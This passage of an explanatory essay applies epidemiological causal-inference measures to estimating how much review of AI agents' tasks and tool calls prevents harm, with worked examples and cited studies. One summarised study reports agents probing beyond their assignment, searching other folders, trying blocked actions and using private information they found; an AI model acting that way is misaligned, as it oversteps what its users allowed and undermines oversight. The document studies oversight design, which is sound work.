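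Greenland concludes that policy should rest on the effects of actions, such as anti-smoking campaigns, not on the effects of removing whatever the actions target. He says that imagining outcomes removed gives a "grossly overoptimistic" picture, because what people can achieve depends on the interventions they have. An AI developer would make the equivalent mistake by counting the incidents in which agents deleted files and presenting that number as the benefit of a plan to prevent deletions. The benefit could be smaller, because an agent that can't delete a file may overwrite it instead, or larger, because a model trained to ask before irreversible steps might avoid other kinds of damage too.

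This criticism applies less to the attributable effect of missing review, because review is something a developer does. But the developer could still ensure that every task gets a review in several ways. It could hire reviewers, have a second model do the reviews, or refuse any task that nobody can review. Refusing the 2,000 tasks in Group C and reviewing the rest would leave 70 harmed tasks out of 8,000, which is 300 fewer than now. That measured reduction is larger than the 260, but the customers would lose the work, and some would probably give the same tasks to a less careful agent.

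Hospital researchers face this problem when they estimate how many deaths would be avoided if no patient caught an infection in hospital. No known treatment prevents every infection, so they implicitly imagine a bundle of preventive measures that does. Steen and colleagues point out that when the bundle is vague, it isn't clear whether it includes the precautions hospitals already take, or how adjusting for those precautions changes the meaning of the estimate. Analysts also can't tell which differences between patients to adjust for, because that depends on what the bundle contains. Finally, the bundle must affect deaths only by preventing infections. An agent developer that promises to eliminate harm from "inadequate oversight" leaves the same questions open, starting with whether "oversight" includes the monitoring the developer already does.

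Levine and Steen and colleagues disagree about how much this matters. Levine argues that it is meaningless to call the fraction the share of disease that could be prevented if no available intervention would lower the risk of exposed people to that of unexposed people. Steen and colleagues think the number is still arguably useful as an upper limit on what imperfect measures could achieve. That is reasonable as long as the measures work only through the route the analyst had in mind. Refusing tasks works through another route, so it can exceed the supposed limit of 260.

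### Two cohorts of AI agents

In *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?* (November 2026), Jiang and Colditz calculated figures of this kind for AI agents. They borrowed the design of long-running health studies, in which researchers follow a group of people, record their habits and see who falls ill. Each agent stands in for a person, and its underlying model for the person's genes. They set the agents' tasks but not their habits, reasoning that an agent told to be curious shows obedience rather than curiosity.

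In Jiang and Colditz's safety study, 200 agents built on nine models each worked through the same 18 data-analysis tasks. Every agent knew which files it needed, but the folder also held others that it had not been told to open or avoid. The study counted opening an unneeded file as "curiosity". It counted going beyond the assignment as "probing", for example by searching other folders, inspecting the machine, trying something the environment blocked or using private information the agent had found. Curiosity occurred in 834 of the 3,600 task runs (23%) and probing in 641 (18%).

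Agents that had already been curious in a task had odds of probing 1.96 times as high as those of agents that had never been curious (95% confidence interval 1.08 to 3.55), after adjustment for the model, the task and how far into the task the agent was. If curiosity causes the extra probing, preventing curiosity would prevent an estimated 160 of the 641 probing events, or 25%, with an interval from 32 to 244 events (5% to 38%).

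A standard formula helps check whether the two results are consistent. *The population-attributable fraction for time-dependent exposures and competing risks* (2019) gives the attributable fraction as the share of harmed cases that had the exposure, multiplied by (RR − 1)/RR, where RR is the risk with the exposure divided by the risk without it. If the odds ratio of 1.96 is close to RR, the second factor is 0.49. A fraction of 25% then implies that curiosity came before about half of the probing events, which is plausible but far more than its 23% share of tasks.

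Jiang and Colditz say that a causal reading requires the right order of events, valid measurement and adequate control of confounding. The study does well on the first two. The logs record every command, and the study counted only curiosity that came before the probing. A separate language model agreed with the scoring rules on more than 98% of tasks, and a human reviewer agreed on all 50 tasks they checked.

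Confounding is the weak point, as Jiang and Colditz acknowledge. An agent that gets stuck may open spare files and then start searching the rest of the machine. Hiding the spare files would not stop that search, because being stuck would cause both. Adjusting for the model and the task doesn't remove this problem, because two agents with the same model can get stuck at different moments. The changing health of the patients in Ghent posed a similar problem, and fuller adjustment there removed most of the apparent effect. Probing was also concentrated in 72 of the 200 agents, which probed in an average of almost nine tasks each, so lasting differences between agents may matter a good deal.

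The change over time doesn't settle whether curiosity caused a quarter of the probing. Curiosity fell from 32% of the first six tasks to 19% of the later twelve, while probing stayed between 17% and 19%. If curiosity did cause a quarter of the probing, in proportion to how common it was, probing should have fallen by only about 2.5 percentage points, which a slight change in task difficulty could hide.

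Another question, from Greenland, is what would remove the curiosity. Jiang and Colditz suggest limiting which files an agent can open. But trying something that the environment blocks counts as probing, so locking a file could increase probing, depending on how the rules score the attempt. Leaving unneeded files out of the folder would avoid this. Researchers could test it by giving a randomly chosen half of the agents a folder without the extra files and comparing how often each half probes. The test wouldn't involve telling any agent how to behave, and it would be far easier to run than a trial that assigned people to smoke.

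The second study looked at reliability. Jiang and Colditz gave 106 agents, built on the same nine models, 20 tasks each and recorded whether they examined the data before deciding how to analyse it. The agents did so in 76% of tasks, and 631 of the 2,120 answers (30%) were wrong or missing. When an agent's rate of checking the data on earlier tasks was one standard deviation higher, its odds of an error on the next task were lower (odds ratio 0.82, interval 0.67 to 0.98). If the link is causal, there would have been about 7% fewer errors had every agent checked as often as the top quarter did (interval 0% to 14%, or 0 to about 88 errors).

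The 25% and the 7% don't show that curiosity is the bigger problem, because they are based on different changes. The 25% is an attributable fraction, calculated as if curiosity disappeared completely. The 7% is calculated for a level of checking that some agents already reach. This makes it a *potential impact fraction*, which *Avoidable Portion of Tobacco-Attributable Acute Care Hospital Days and Its Cost* defines as the proportional fall in harm when an exposure changes to some stated alternative. A study of curiosity could come closer to the reliability study by estimating the harm if every agent were as restrained as the least curious quarter, but that would still mean removing curiosity completely, because 45% of the agents were never curious.

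The more modest target is more plausible, but the association may still not be causal. Agents that check often may also be more careful in other ways, and an agent that checks only because it was told to may not examine what it finds carefully. Jiang and Colditz also caution that neither study shows how agents behave in real deployments, where their habits and tasks may differ.

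## Measuring an achievable change in coverage

Full coverage would prevent 260 of the 370 harms in the worked example, but the developer can't achieve it because reviewers can't see 2,000 of the tasks. To decide what to do next, the developer needs the effect of a change it could make. That effect is E[Y] − E[Y(d)], where d is any stated rule for which tasks get the measure and E[Y(d)] is the average harm if the developer followed the rule. This is the general form of the population intervention effect. The attributable effect is the special case in which every task gets the measure.

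Only the tasks that gain or lose a review under the new rule affect the result, because the outcomes of all other tasks stay the same and cancel out of the formula. Each added review prevents an average of 0.005 harms in Group A (1% minus 0.5%) and 0.08 in Group B (10% minus 2%). To find the effect of a change, we multiply each figure by the number of reviews added in that group, counting withdrawn reviews as negative, and add the two results. This assumes that the reviewed and unreviewed tasks within a group are alike.

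Medical researchers have used the formula for changes much smaller than treating everyone. *Marginal Interventional Effects* (Zhou and Opacic, 2022) gives the example of a study of American nurses. The study estimated how their 20-year risk of coronary heart disease would have changed if those who exercised for less than 30 minutes a day had exercised for exactly 30. Nothing would have changed for nurses who already did more.

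### Exposure effects and population intervention effects

The terms "exposure effects" and "population intervention effects" come from the epidemiologist Daniel Westreich. Exposure effects compare always being exposed with never being exposed, while population intervention effects start from the exposures people actually have. In a 2014 paper, Westreich suggested that exposure effects may be less useful for predicting what a realistic public health programme would do.

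Westreich illustrated the difference with women who began HIV therapy in Johannesburg between 2004 and 2011. The exposure was becoming pregnant after starting therapy, and the outcome was virological failure, meaning that the drugs no longer control the virus. He used the parametric g-formula, a method in which the analyst models how each woman's health and chance of pregnancy depend on her history, then uses the models to simulate the whole group under different scenarios. The analyst can estimate both kinds of effect with the same models by changing which scenarios to compare.

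*Pregnancy and Virologic Response to Antiretroviral Therapy in South Africa* (Westreich, Cole and colleagues, 2011), an earlier study from the same city, followed 5,494 women and recorded 541 pregnancies. Pregnancy was associated with a rate of virological failure 1.34 times as high (95% confidence limits 1.02 and 1.78). A woman thinking of having a child would want to know this ratio. But only about a tenth of the women became pregnant, so preventing every pregnancy would have prevented only about 3% of the failures. This rough figure is probably too high, because it treats the ratio of rates as a ratio of risks and counts each pregnancy as if it had begun on the first day of therapy. A real contraception programme would prevent only some of the pregnancies, and preventing half of them would have prevented under 2% of the failures.

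In 2017 Westreich complained that epidemiologists lacked a clear vocabulary for this kind of work and proposed a taxonomy of effects. In the worked example, its population average causal effect is the difference of 350 harms between always reviewing and never reviewing, and its population attributable effect is the 260 harms that moving from current to full coverage would prevent. The taxonomy also includes the generalized intervention effect and the dynamic intervention effect, which are for changes that stop short of treating everyone. A dynamic intervention also takes each person's characteristics into account.

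*Causal inference for calibrated scaling interventions on time-to-event processes* (2025) distinguishes static, dynamic and stochastic interventions. A static intervention gives everyone the same treatment, a dynamic one bases treatment on each subject's characteristics, and a stochastic one assigns treatment with probabilities that the analyst chooses. A developer could use any of these to extend review to more cases.

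### Reviewing everything within reach

If the developer reviewed all 8,000 tasks in Groups A and B, harm would occur in 30 + 40 + 200 = 270 tasks, or 100 fewer than now. Group A would account for 20 of the harms prevented and Group B for 80. The 260 harms attributable to missing coverage therefore split into 100 that the developer could prevent and 160 that are out of reach. Its present reviewers already prevent another 90, so the average exposure effect has three parts:

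350 = 90 already prevented + 100 achievable + 160 out of reach.

The evidence for the last two parts is very different. The records contain both reviewed and unreviewed tasks from each of the two groups that make up the 100, but the 160 depends on the assumed harm rate for reviewed tasks in Group C.

The split also meets Levine's requirement that any claim that harm is preventable be based on a specific intervention. She adds that the intervention must not alter any other risk factor. For the 100 harms, the intervention is to hire enough reviewers for another 5,000 tasks. For the 160, the developer would have to invent a tool or renegotiate contracts, and either might change the agent's behavior in other ways.

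Reviewing everything within reach is already a dynamic rule, because it treats Group C differently from the others. *Incremental causal effects* (Bonvini, McClean and colleagues, 2021) describes a rule of this kind for people on probation in the United States. The treatment is attending behavioural health services such as talk therapy, and the outcome is another arrest. Some probationers must attend as a condition of their probation, and others will almost certainly never go. The rule changes treatment only for the remaining people, who could plausibly either attend or not.

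Bonvini and colleagues then compare treating all the people in the middle with treating none of them. For agent review, this gives 460 − 270 = 190 harms prevented. An analyst could get the same 190 by discarding Group C and comparing always reviewing with never reviewing the remaining 8,000 tasks. The effect is 2.4 percentage points among those 8,000 tasks, which are the ones within reach, but 1.9 points among all the agent's tasks. A developer that quoted the higher figure for its whole deployment would exaggerate the benefit by a quarter.

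### Choosing which tasks to review

Suppose the developer reviewed all 2,000 tasks in Group B and no others. Harm would occur in 60 tasks in Group A, 40 in Group B and 200 in Group C, for a total of 300. This is 70 fewer than now, even though the developer would review 2,000 tasks instead of 3,000.

The 70 is a net figure, because customers with routine tasks would lose their reviews and suffer 60 harms instead of 50. If the developer kept all 3,000 reviews and used the spare 1,000 in Group A, 295 tasks would end in harm instead of 300. Some developers might still prefer this, if only because they could not easily explain to routine customers why nobody checks their tasks any more.

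Codex auto-review and OpenAI's layered monitoring already follow rules like this. To work out E[Y(d)] for such a rule, an analyst has to use the features available to the system when it chooses. This looks easy in the worked example because every task is labelled correctly.

Suppose instead that the developer's software recognises 80% of Group B tasks and wrongly places 10% of Group A tasks in Group B. Reviewers then check 1,600 risky tasks and 600 routine ones. Harm occurs in 57 tasks in Group A, 72 in Group B and 200 in Group C, or 329 altogether. The rule now prevents 41 harms instead of 70, even though it uses 200 more reviews. Even this estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that the risky tasks the software misses are no more dangerous than the ones it finds. Tasks in which an agent hides what it is doing might be both harder to recognise and more dangerous.

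Someone also has to identify the groups. Reviewers should be sent to the group in which review reduces harm the most. Developers who instead train a model to predict which tasks will end in harm, and review the riskiest ones, may choose the wrong group. If there were a fourth group in which 20% of tasks ended in harm with or without review, the model would rank it first, but reviewing those tasks would prevent no harm.

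*Utilising causal inference methods to estimate effects and strategise interventions* (Duong, Senadeera and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates a method for finding groups that differ in the size of the effect. Duong and colleagues used the 2017–18 Australian National Health Survey to estimate how getting enough exercise affects adults' body mass index. Their "causal tree" uses simple rules to divide people into subgroups, chosen so that the effects differ as much as possible between them. The method chooses the subgroups using a random half of the data and measures the effects in the other half, because finding and measuring large differences in the same data would pick up some that were due to chance. They then compare strategies for targeting exercise at particular subgroups.

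Some of the method's limits would also matter for agent logs. Different random halves can produce different subgroups, so Duong and colleagues average over many trees, which they call a causal forest. They also acknowledge that in a survey taken at one time, a high body mass index may be the reason someone exercises little. Agent logs avoid this problem because they record the order of events. But if reviewers choose the tasks that look worst, the results could still be biased, because the method adjusts only for recorded features.

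### Raising the odds of review

A developer often can't decide which tasks get reviewed, but can make review more likely. OpenAI, for example, would do this by recommending auto-review to Codex customers. Similarly, Bonvini and colleagues note that it is hard to imagine forcing probationers to attend talk therapy, or to stay away from it, but a grant for bus fares would make attendance more likely.

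When a safety measure cannot be applied to every case, one recommended quantity to estimate is the *incremental effect*, which is the change in the average outcome when everyone's odds of treatment are multiplied by the same number. The odds are the chance of treatment divided by the chance of no treatment. If a group's present coverage is p and the multiplier is δ, its new coverage is δp/(1 − p + δp).

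Suppose the developer doubles the odds of review, so that δ = 2. In Group A the chance of review is one in three, which means odds of 1 to 2. Doubling them gives odds of 1 to 1, so coverage rises to a half. In Group B the odds rise from 1 to 1 to 2 to 1, so coverage rises from a half to two-thirds. In Group C the odds are zero, so doubling them leaves coverage at zero. Harm would occur in 45 tasks in Group A, about 93 in Group B and 200 in Group C. The total is about 338, so the change prevents about 32 harms.

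| Odds of review multiplied by | Coverage in A | Coverage in B | Coverage in C | Reviews | Harmed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 460 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 33% | 0% | 1,867 | 401 |
| 1 (present practice) | 33% | 50% | 0% | 3,000 | 370 |
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 0% | 4,333 | 338 |
| 5 | 71% | 83% | 0% | 5,952 | 305 |
| 10 | 83% | 91% | 0% | 6,818 | 290 |
| No upper limit | 100% | 100% | 0% | 8,000 | 270 |

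The table runs from 460 harms when nothing is reviewed to 270 when everything within reach is reviewed. No multiplier, however large, reduces the total to the 110 harms under full coverage.

This is why the incremental effect needs no positivity in Group C. The average harm in a group under any such change is

(new coverage × harm rate with review) + (1 − new coverage) × harm rate without review.

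Nobody knows the harm rate with review in Group C, but the formula multiplies it by zero, so the answer would be 338 whether the rate was 2% or 50%. The other conditions must still hold. If reviewers pick tasks for reasons that nobody recorded, the harm rates for Groups A and B will be wrong, and so will the incremental effect.

Other ways of raising coverage by chance lack this advantage. Zhou and Opacic list one that adds the same amount to everyone's probability of treatment. If the developer raised the chance of review by ten percentage points in every group, it would have to review 200 tasks in Group C. The estimate would then be 35 harms prevented, 16 of which would come from the assumed rate for tasks that no reviewer can see.

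The same feature makes incremental effects useless for some decisions. Suppose the developer has never reviewed one workload because it hasn't connected the reviewing software yet. The odds of review there are also zero, so multiplying them can't show the benefit of connecting the software, even though this could be the most valuable step available. The rule for probationers has the same weakness if an analyst applies it to past records, because it doesn't change the treatment of anyone who was very unlikely to be treated. To estimate the effect of closing a gap in the rollout, the developer needs a different rule d and some other evidence about how well review would work there.

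Doubling the odds also uses reviewers inefficiently, because it adds 1,000 reviews in Group A and only 333 in Group B. Multiplying the odds by ten takes 3,818 extra reviews to prevent 80 harms. A developer who could choose which tasks to review could prevent the same number with 1,000 reviews in Group B. So the incremental effect makes most sense as a forecast of a general effort to increase review, such as a recommendation to all customers. Even then, a recommendation is unlikely to multiply every customer's odds by the same number. Cautious customers may respond first, and their tasks may be the safest.

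### The effect of each added review

Reviews cost money, so a developer may care more about the harm prevented per review than about the total prevented. Zhou and Opacic define the *interventional effect* as the change in the average outcome divided by the change in the share of people treated. In Group B, 1,000 more reviews would prevent 80 harms, or one for every 12.5 reviews, while in Group A, 4,000 more would prevent 20, or one for every 200.

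An overall average would hide this difference between the groups. The average exposure effect of 3.5 points suggests that about every 29 reviews prevent one harm, which understates the benefit of reviewing Group B and greatly overstates it for Group A. Reviewing every case within reach would prevent one harm for every 50 added reviews. A manager who saw only that figure might reject the whole expansion as too expensive, even though the first fifth of it would bring four-fifths of the benefit.

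Zhou and Opacic have the same concern about education policy. A programme that encourages teenagers to apply to college may change the decisions of only the small fraction who were already close to going. If these students gain more from college than the average student, the average effect of college over all school leavers understates the programme's benefit.

They also define a marginal version, the effect per person when the change in treatment is vanishingly small. If exchangeability holds, this is an average of the group effects, weighted by how fast coverage rises in each group. It therefore depends on how the developer distributes the first few extra reviews. If each group gets them in proportion to the reviews it has now, they prevent 3.0 harms per 100 reviews, which is the effect among covered tasks. The figure is 2.5 if the developer slightly raises the odds of review in every group,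 and 8 if all the extra reviews go to Group B.

The ratio stops making sense when a change adds reviews in one place and removes them in another. Reviewing only Group B prevents 70 harms with 1,000 fewer reviews. Dividing 70 by −1,000 gives −0.07, as if each review caused harm. If the developer reallocated its 3,000 reviews without changing the total, the denominator would be zero. Zhou and Opacic acknowledge that their measure can't evaluate a change that only redistributes treatment, and they consider only changes that move everyone's chance of treatment in the same direction. For a reallocation, the developer should use the plain difference, E[Y] − E[Y(d)].

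All of these calculations assume that harm rates stay fixed while coverage changes, which Zhou and Opacic call *system invariance*. This assumption requires that the intervention affect outcomes only by changing who gets treated, and they consider it more plausible for small changes than for large ones. If the share of people with degrees rose from 20% to 80%, for example, a degree would probably no longer be worth the same salary.

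Overworked reviewers could also make the assumption false. Suppose reviewers stay as accurate as they are now with 4,000 tasks, but with 8,000 they become careless and harm occurs in 5% of the Group B tasks they review. Then 290 tasks would end in harm with 4,000 reviews, including all of Group B, and 330 would with 8,000. The second expansion would increase harm despite costing four times as much as the first. A developer could guard against this by expanding in steps and measuring the harm rates again after each one.

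Review has effects besides preventing harm, and these also grow with coverage. *Are social causes so different from all other causes?*, a comment on Greenland's criticism of health research, argues that studies of causes give poor estimates of what an intervention will achieve. It recommends directly comparing alternative actions, including doing nothing, and counting their effects on several areas of health instead of one. For an agent, the equivalent would be to count delayed and abandoned tasks along with harmful ones. Delaying 4,000 routine tasks to prevent 20 harms may be worthwhile if the harms are deleted databases, but probably isn't if they are badly formatted reports.

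### Applying the result to another developer

The population intervention effect depends on how much a developer already reviews, so one developer's result may be badly wrong for another. Suppose three developers have the same tasks and equally good reviewers. The first reviews 3,000 tasks, as in the worked example, and could prevent another 100 harms by reviewing everything within reach. The second reviews nothing and could prevent 190. The third already reviews all 8,000 tasks and could prevent no more. If the second developer relied on the first one's result, it would underestimate the number of harms it could prevent by almost half.

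A result can also go out of date within the same company. After the first developer adds its 1,000 reviews in Group B, the achievable reduction falls from 100 harms to 20. Continuing to quote 100 would count 80 harms twice.

I don't think this is a good reason to abandon the measure, because what we would gain always depends on what we already do.

Companies can solve this by sharing the parts of the calculation instead of the total. The harm rates with and without review in each group may well be similar at another company with similar tasks, and that company can combine them with its own coverage and mix of tasks.

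Even the group rates may not hold in other settings. Ahern (2016), in *Population Intervention Measures to Connect Research Findings to Policy*, favours population intervention measures for informing policy but warns that effects differ with the characteristics of the population. A "risky" task at a bank may have little in common with a "risky" task at a games studio. Westreich, Edwards and colleagues (2016), in *Causal Impact*, treat the population intervention effect as one of three things that decision-makers need, and a developer that uses harm rates from elsewhere relies on all three. The other two are internal validity, meaning that the study is right about the people it studied, and external validity, meaning that its results hold for the people the decision will affect.

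### Choosing the baseline and the reach

Developers have some freedom in choosing what to compare, and they may choose a comparison that makes their results look better. A developer that has just extended review to every case it can reach could say that review cuts harm by 41%, from 460 to 270. That is true compared with no review at all. But the extension itself cut harm by 27%, from 370 to 270, and the earlier drop from 460 to 370 came from reviews the developer was already doing.

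The result also depends on which period the developer treats as "present practice". Suppose it picks a month when half the reviewers were away and the rest checked only 1,000 tasks in Group A and 500 in Group B. Harm would have occurred in 415 tasks, and the same expansion would seem to prevent 145 harms instead of 100.

A developer that wants to avoid spending money has the opposite incentive, to define reach narrowly. It might say the 1,000 unreviewed tasks in Group B are out of reach because their customers dislike delays. Its achievable effect would then be only 20 harms, and it could claim to be doing nearly everything it can.

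| Choice of baseline and reach | Already prevented | Achievable | Out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present coverage, 8,000 tasks within reach | 90 | 100 | 160 |
| Month with half the usual reviews | 45 | 145 | 160 |
| 1,000 Group B tasks declared out of reach | 90 | 20 | 240 |

Every row adds up to 350, so the developer can move harms between columns but can't change the total. This is a good reason to state more than one effect. If the developer says that reviewing everything within reach would prevent 190 harms compared with never reviewing and 100 compared with present practice, a reader can subtract to find that the current reviewers prevent 90. If the developer used the understaffed month to represent present practice, the two figures would be 190 and 145. The reader would then see that reviewers prevented only 45 harms in that month, and could ask whether it was typical.

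Reporting both figures gives less protection against a narrow definition of reach, because both figures shrink together. They become 110 and 20, and the difference is still 90. Readers can't tell from these numbers that the developer excluded 1,000 tasks it could have reviewed. They could tell from the 240 harms in the last column, but that column includes Group C, where the estimate is based on a guess, so a developer could plausibly leave it out. Readers would need to know why each kind of task is out of reach, since a closed network is a much better reason to exclude a task than a customer's impatience.

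Reach depends on how much the developer is willing to spend or to annoy its customers, so reasonable people could disagree about whether the 1,000 tasks fall within reach. They could still agree that the answer determines whether 80 preventable harms count as the developer's responsibility or as the result of a limit on what it can do.

Finally, if a developer is already changing its practice, the better baseline may be the practice it plans to adopt. Suppose the developer has committed to reviewing the rest of Group B next month, and someone now proposes hiring more staff to review all of Group A too. Together, the two steps would prevent 100 more harms than present practice does, but the Group B review would prevent 80 of those without the new staff. The relevant figure for deciding whether to hire them is therefore 20, assuming the developer keeps its promise about Group B.

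## Measuring checks that recur during one agent task

So far the worked example has treated review as happening once per task or not at all. Real agents may make dozens of tool calls in one task, and reviewers may check only some of them. If a task has ten tool calls, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to choose which ones to review, and comparing always reviewing with never reviewing covers two of these.

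An early check can also change what the agent does later and how many more times it can be checked. For example, if a reviewer stops an agent from cancelling the wrong order, the agent may look up the right one, ask the customer a question or give up.

*Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, 2026) defines three effects for checks that recur during one agent task. It estimates them with experiments that randomize, at each tool call, whether a reviewer checks the call.

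### A task with two actions

Suppose an agent takes two actions in each task. Each unreviewed action has a 0.2 probability of causing harm, independently of the other, and a reviewed action never causes harm. A task counts as harmed if either action causes harm.

With no review, 36 of every 100 tasks end in harm, because 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36. In 16 of them only the first action is harmful, in another 16 only the second is, and in 4 both are. Reviewing only the first action prevents 16 harms, and so does reviewing only the second. Neither helps in the 4 tasks where both actions are harmful, because the unreviewed action still causes harm. Reviewing both prevents all 36, 4 more than the two separate effects added together.

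Suppose a coin flip determines whether the second action is reviewed. Reviewing the first action prevents 20 harms per 100 tasks when the second is also reviewed and 16 when it is not, for an average of 18.

Doubling 18 gives 36, but doubling only works here because there are two actions and the coin is fair. If reviewers checked the other action 80% of the time, a single review would prevent 19.2 harms per 100 tasks, and doubling that would give 38.4, which is more harms than there are to prevent.

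### Three effects

Let H_t be the recorded history of a task up to decision point t, including the action the agent is proposing. Let Y_t(1; d) be the outcome of the whole task if a reviewer checks that action and the rule d decides about all later checks. Y_t(0; d) is the outcome if the reviewer skips this action and d decides about the rest. The effect of the single check, called a *blip*, is

b(h; d) = E[Y_t(0; d) − Y_t(1; d) | H_t = h].

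As before, Y = 1 means harm, so a positive blip means the check helps. Sawarni and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, and in their two experiments on review, a positive number means more success.

The *blip with random continuation* is b(h; g), where g stands for the coin flips used in the experiment. For the first action in the example, it is 18 harms per 100 tasks. The *blip with no later checks* is b(h; never), which is 16. The *policy gain* compares a rule for the whole task with never checking anything:

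E[Y(never)] − E[Y(d)].

If the rule is to review both actions, the gain is 36. A rule can also be selective, like the dynamic rules for whole tasks. For example, a developer could review every proposed order cancellation and nothing else.

To report a blip for a kind of action, Sawarni and colleagues average it over a group G of decision points:

τ(G; d) = E_g[sum of b(H_t; d) over the points in G] / E_g[number of points in G].

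The subscript g means the decision points come from runs with random checks, even when the blip is defined assuming no later checks. Each decision counts equally, so a task with six cancellations has six times the weight of a task with one.

A blip is the effect of a check per use, while the policy gain is an effect per task. A check that prevents 2 harms per 100 uses could matter more than one that prevents 7 if agents need the first in every task and the second in one task out of ten.

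The policy gain also differs from the population intervention effect because its baseline is no checks rather than present practice. Suppose the developer already flips a coin to decide whether to review each action. Then 19 tasks in 100 end in harm (1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19), so present practice has a gain of 17. Reviewing both actions has a gain of 36, so switching to it would prevent harm in 19 more tasks per 100.

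### Why the blips don't add up

The gap between 32 and 36 in the example is small, but it can be much larger when one check changes what happens next. For example, reviewing the first action might lead the agent to try a workaround, which raises the second action's probability of harm from 0.2 to 0.3. Or 20 tasks in 100 might each contain a single danger that reviewing either of two steps would stop, such as a deletion that the agent prepares in one step and carries out in the next.

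| Harms prevented per 100 tasks | Independent actions | Review leads to a workaround | One danger, two chances to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review the first action, no later check | 16 | 6 | 20 |
| Review the first action, coin flip for the second | 18 | 13 | 10 |
| Review both actions | 36 | 36 | 20 |

In the workaround case, a developer who tested only the first review might abandon it, even though reviewing both actions works perfectly. If the workaround raised the second probability to 0.4, reviewing only the first action would cause 4 extra harms per 100 tasks. When there is one danger and two chances to stop it, a developer could instead overestimate the benefit of reviewing both actions. Each review prevents 20 harms on its own, so adding the two results would predict 40 prevented harms, but reviewing both actions prevents only 20.

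The effects add up if we measure each one on top of those already counted. With independent actions, reviewing the second action prevents 16 harms, and adding a review of the first prevents another 20, for a total of 36. Sawarni and colleagues use the same principle to estimate policy gains from randomised runs. They correct each run's outcome for every point where the coin flip differed from the rule, using a blip, which is the effect of one check when the rule decides all later checks.

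### Trials that randomise over and over

This design comes from *micro-randomised trials* of health apps. At each decision point, the app randomly chooses whether to send the user a prompt, such as a suggestion to be more active. This may happen hundreds of times for one participant. *Estimating Time-Varying Causal Excursion Effect in Mobile Health with Binary Outcomes* (2019) calls the effect of a prompt a "causal excursion effect" because it compares two brief departures from the trial's own schedule.

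Lin and Qian (2026), in *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome*, point out that this depends on how often the trial sends prompts and doesn't compare always sending the prompt with never sending it. They still consider it useful for improving an app, because it indicates whether sending more or fewer prompts in a given situation would work better than the trial's schedule. A developer that reviews half of all tool calls at random could use the blip with random continuation in the same way. If it is positive for order cancellations, the developer has a reason to review more of them but doesn't yet know what reviewing all of them would achieve.

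Most of these trials measure an outcome soon after the prompt, such as the number of steps in the next 30 minutes. Qian (2025), in *Distal Causal Excursion Effects*, extends the method to outcomes at the end of the trial, which is closer to what matters for an agent's task. One of his examples has two decision points, and the first prompt makes a person less likely to be eligible for the second. The effect of the first prompt on the final outcome is

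β₁ − β₂pρ₁,

where β₁ and β₂ are the direct benefits of the two prompts, p is the chance that an eligible person gets the second one, and ρ₁ is the amount by which the first prompt lowers the chance of being eligible. If both benefits are 5 and ρ₁ is 0.4, the first prompt is worth 4 in a trial that prompts half the time and 3 in a trial that prompts whenever it can. The people and the prompts are identical in both trials. Agent review could have a similar cost if a reviewed agent often hands the customer over to a human, since this ends the task and with it any chance of further checks.

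Qian also analysed HeartSteps, a trial of activity suggestions, and found that suggestions early in the trial had a stronger effect on long-term habits than later ones. The timing of checks may matter for agents too, although agents don't form habits within a task the way people do over several weeks.

### Estimates that need a model

Estimating the blip with random continuation requires very few assumptions because reviews are assigned at random. Whenever an agent proposed a cancellation, chance alone decided whether it was reviewed, and later reviews were random either way. The difference in outcomes between reviewed and unreviewed proposals therefore estimates the effect. Sawarni and colleagues also predict each outcome to make the estimate more precise. Because they know the probability of review, their weighting method remains valid even when the predictions are wrong. They still have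 to assume consistency and no interference between runs.

The other two effects are harder to estimate, because few randomised runs happen to follow the rule in question. If every task had ten tool calls, only one run in 1,024 would have no reviews, or about two in an experiment with 2,280 runs.

*Structural nested mean models* get around this by using all the runs and removing the effects of later checks. *Structural Nested Models and G-estimation* (Vansteelandt and Joffe, 2014) describes this as "peeling off" the treatments. The analyst starts with the last check and works backwards.

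In the example with two independent actions, the analyst first estimates that reviewing the second action prevents 20 harms per 100 tasks if the first action got a review and 16 if it didn't. The analyst then adds this harm back to the runs in which the second action got a review. This raises the average from 10 to 20 harms per 100 tasks for runs with a review of the first action, and from 28 to 36 for runs without one. These are the harm rates that would have occurred if nobody had reviewed the second action, and the difference between them is the blip of 16.

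Epidemiologists developed these models for data in which treatment was not randomly assigned. Vansteelandt and Joffe describe dialysis patients who take a drug for anaemia. Patients with worse anaemia get higher doses and tend to be sicker, so an analyst who ignores anaemia may blame the drug for deaths it didn't cause. But earlier doses reduce anaemia, so an analyst who adjusts for it in an ordinary regression removes part of the benefit of those doses from the estimate.

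Agent logs would have the same problem if reviewers paid more attention to agents that had already made mistakes. Earlier reviews prevent some mistakes, and the mistakes that still occur attract more reviews and predict failure. Assigning reviews at random stops mistakes from influencing which agents are reviewed, but adjusting for all the mistakes in a task would still hide some of the benefit of the early reviews.

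These models require an assumption about how the blip depends on the history. For one benchmark, Sawarni and colleagues calculated the blip from 24 features of the history, such as which tool the agent proposed and whether an earlier call had failed, and let the coefficients differ between four phases of the task. If the true blip depends on something else, the estimates can be wrong and their confidence intervals too narrow, however many runs there are. Choosing the features that best predict the blip with random continuation wouldn't rule out this error, since a model that predicts that blip correctly can still be wrong about what happens when nobody makes any later checks.

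### Results for agent review

Sawarni and colleagues tested the method on τ-bench Retail, in which a customer-support agent looks up accounts and changes orders for simulated customers. The agents ran on two small models, GPT-5 nano and Claude Haiku 5.5. A stronger model, GPT-6 Luna, reviewed each proposed tool call with probability one half. It could approve the call, replace it or suggest a question for the customer. Each agent attempted 228 tasks ten times, for 2,280 randomised runs per agent.

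For GPT-5 nano, reviewing either lookups or changes to records increased the success rate. The effect was clear for cancelling orders and changing the items in them, but the interval for changing the payment method included zero. For Claude Haiku 5.5, reviewing lookups had almost no effect on average, although reviewing lookups of account details seemed to help.

The most useful part of the study is a test of the model-based policy gains. For GPT-5 nano, the researchers chose nine selective rules, each of which reviews only one kind of call. They used the model-based method to estimate each rule's gain from the 2,280 randomised runs, then estimated it directly by having the agent follow each rule in 456 new runs. Both methods gave positive gains for all nine rules, and eight of the nine direct estimates were inside the model-based 95% intervals.

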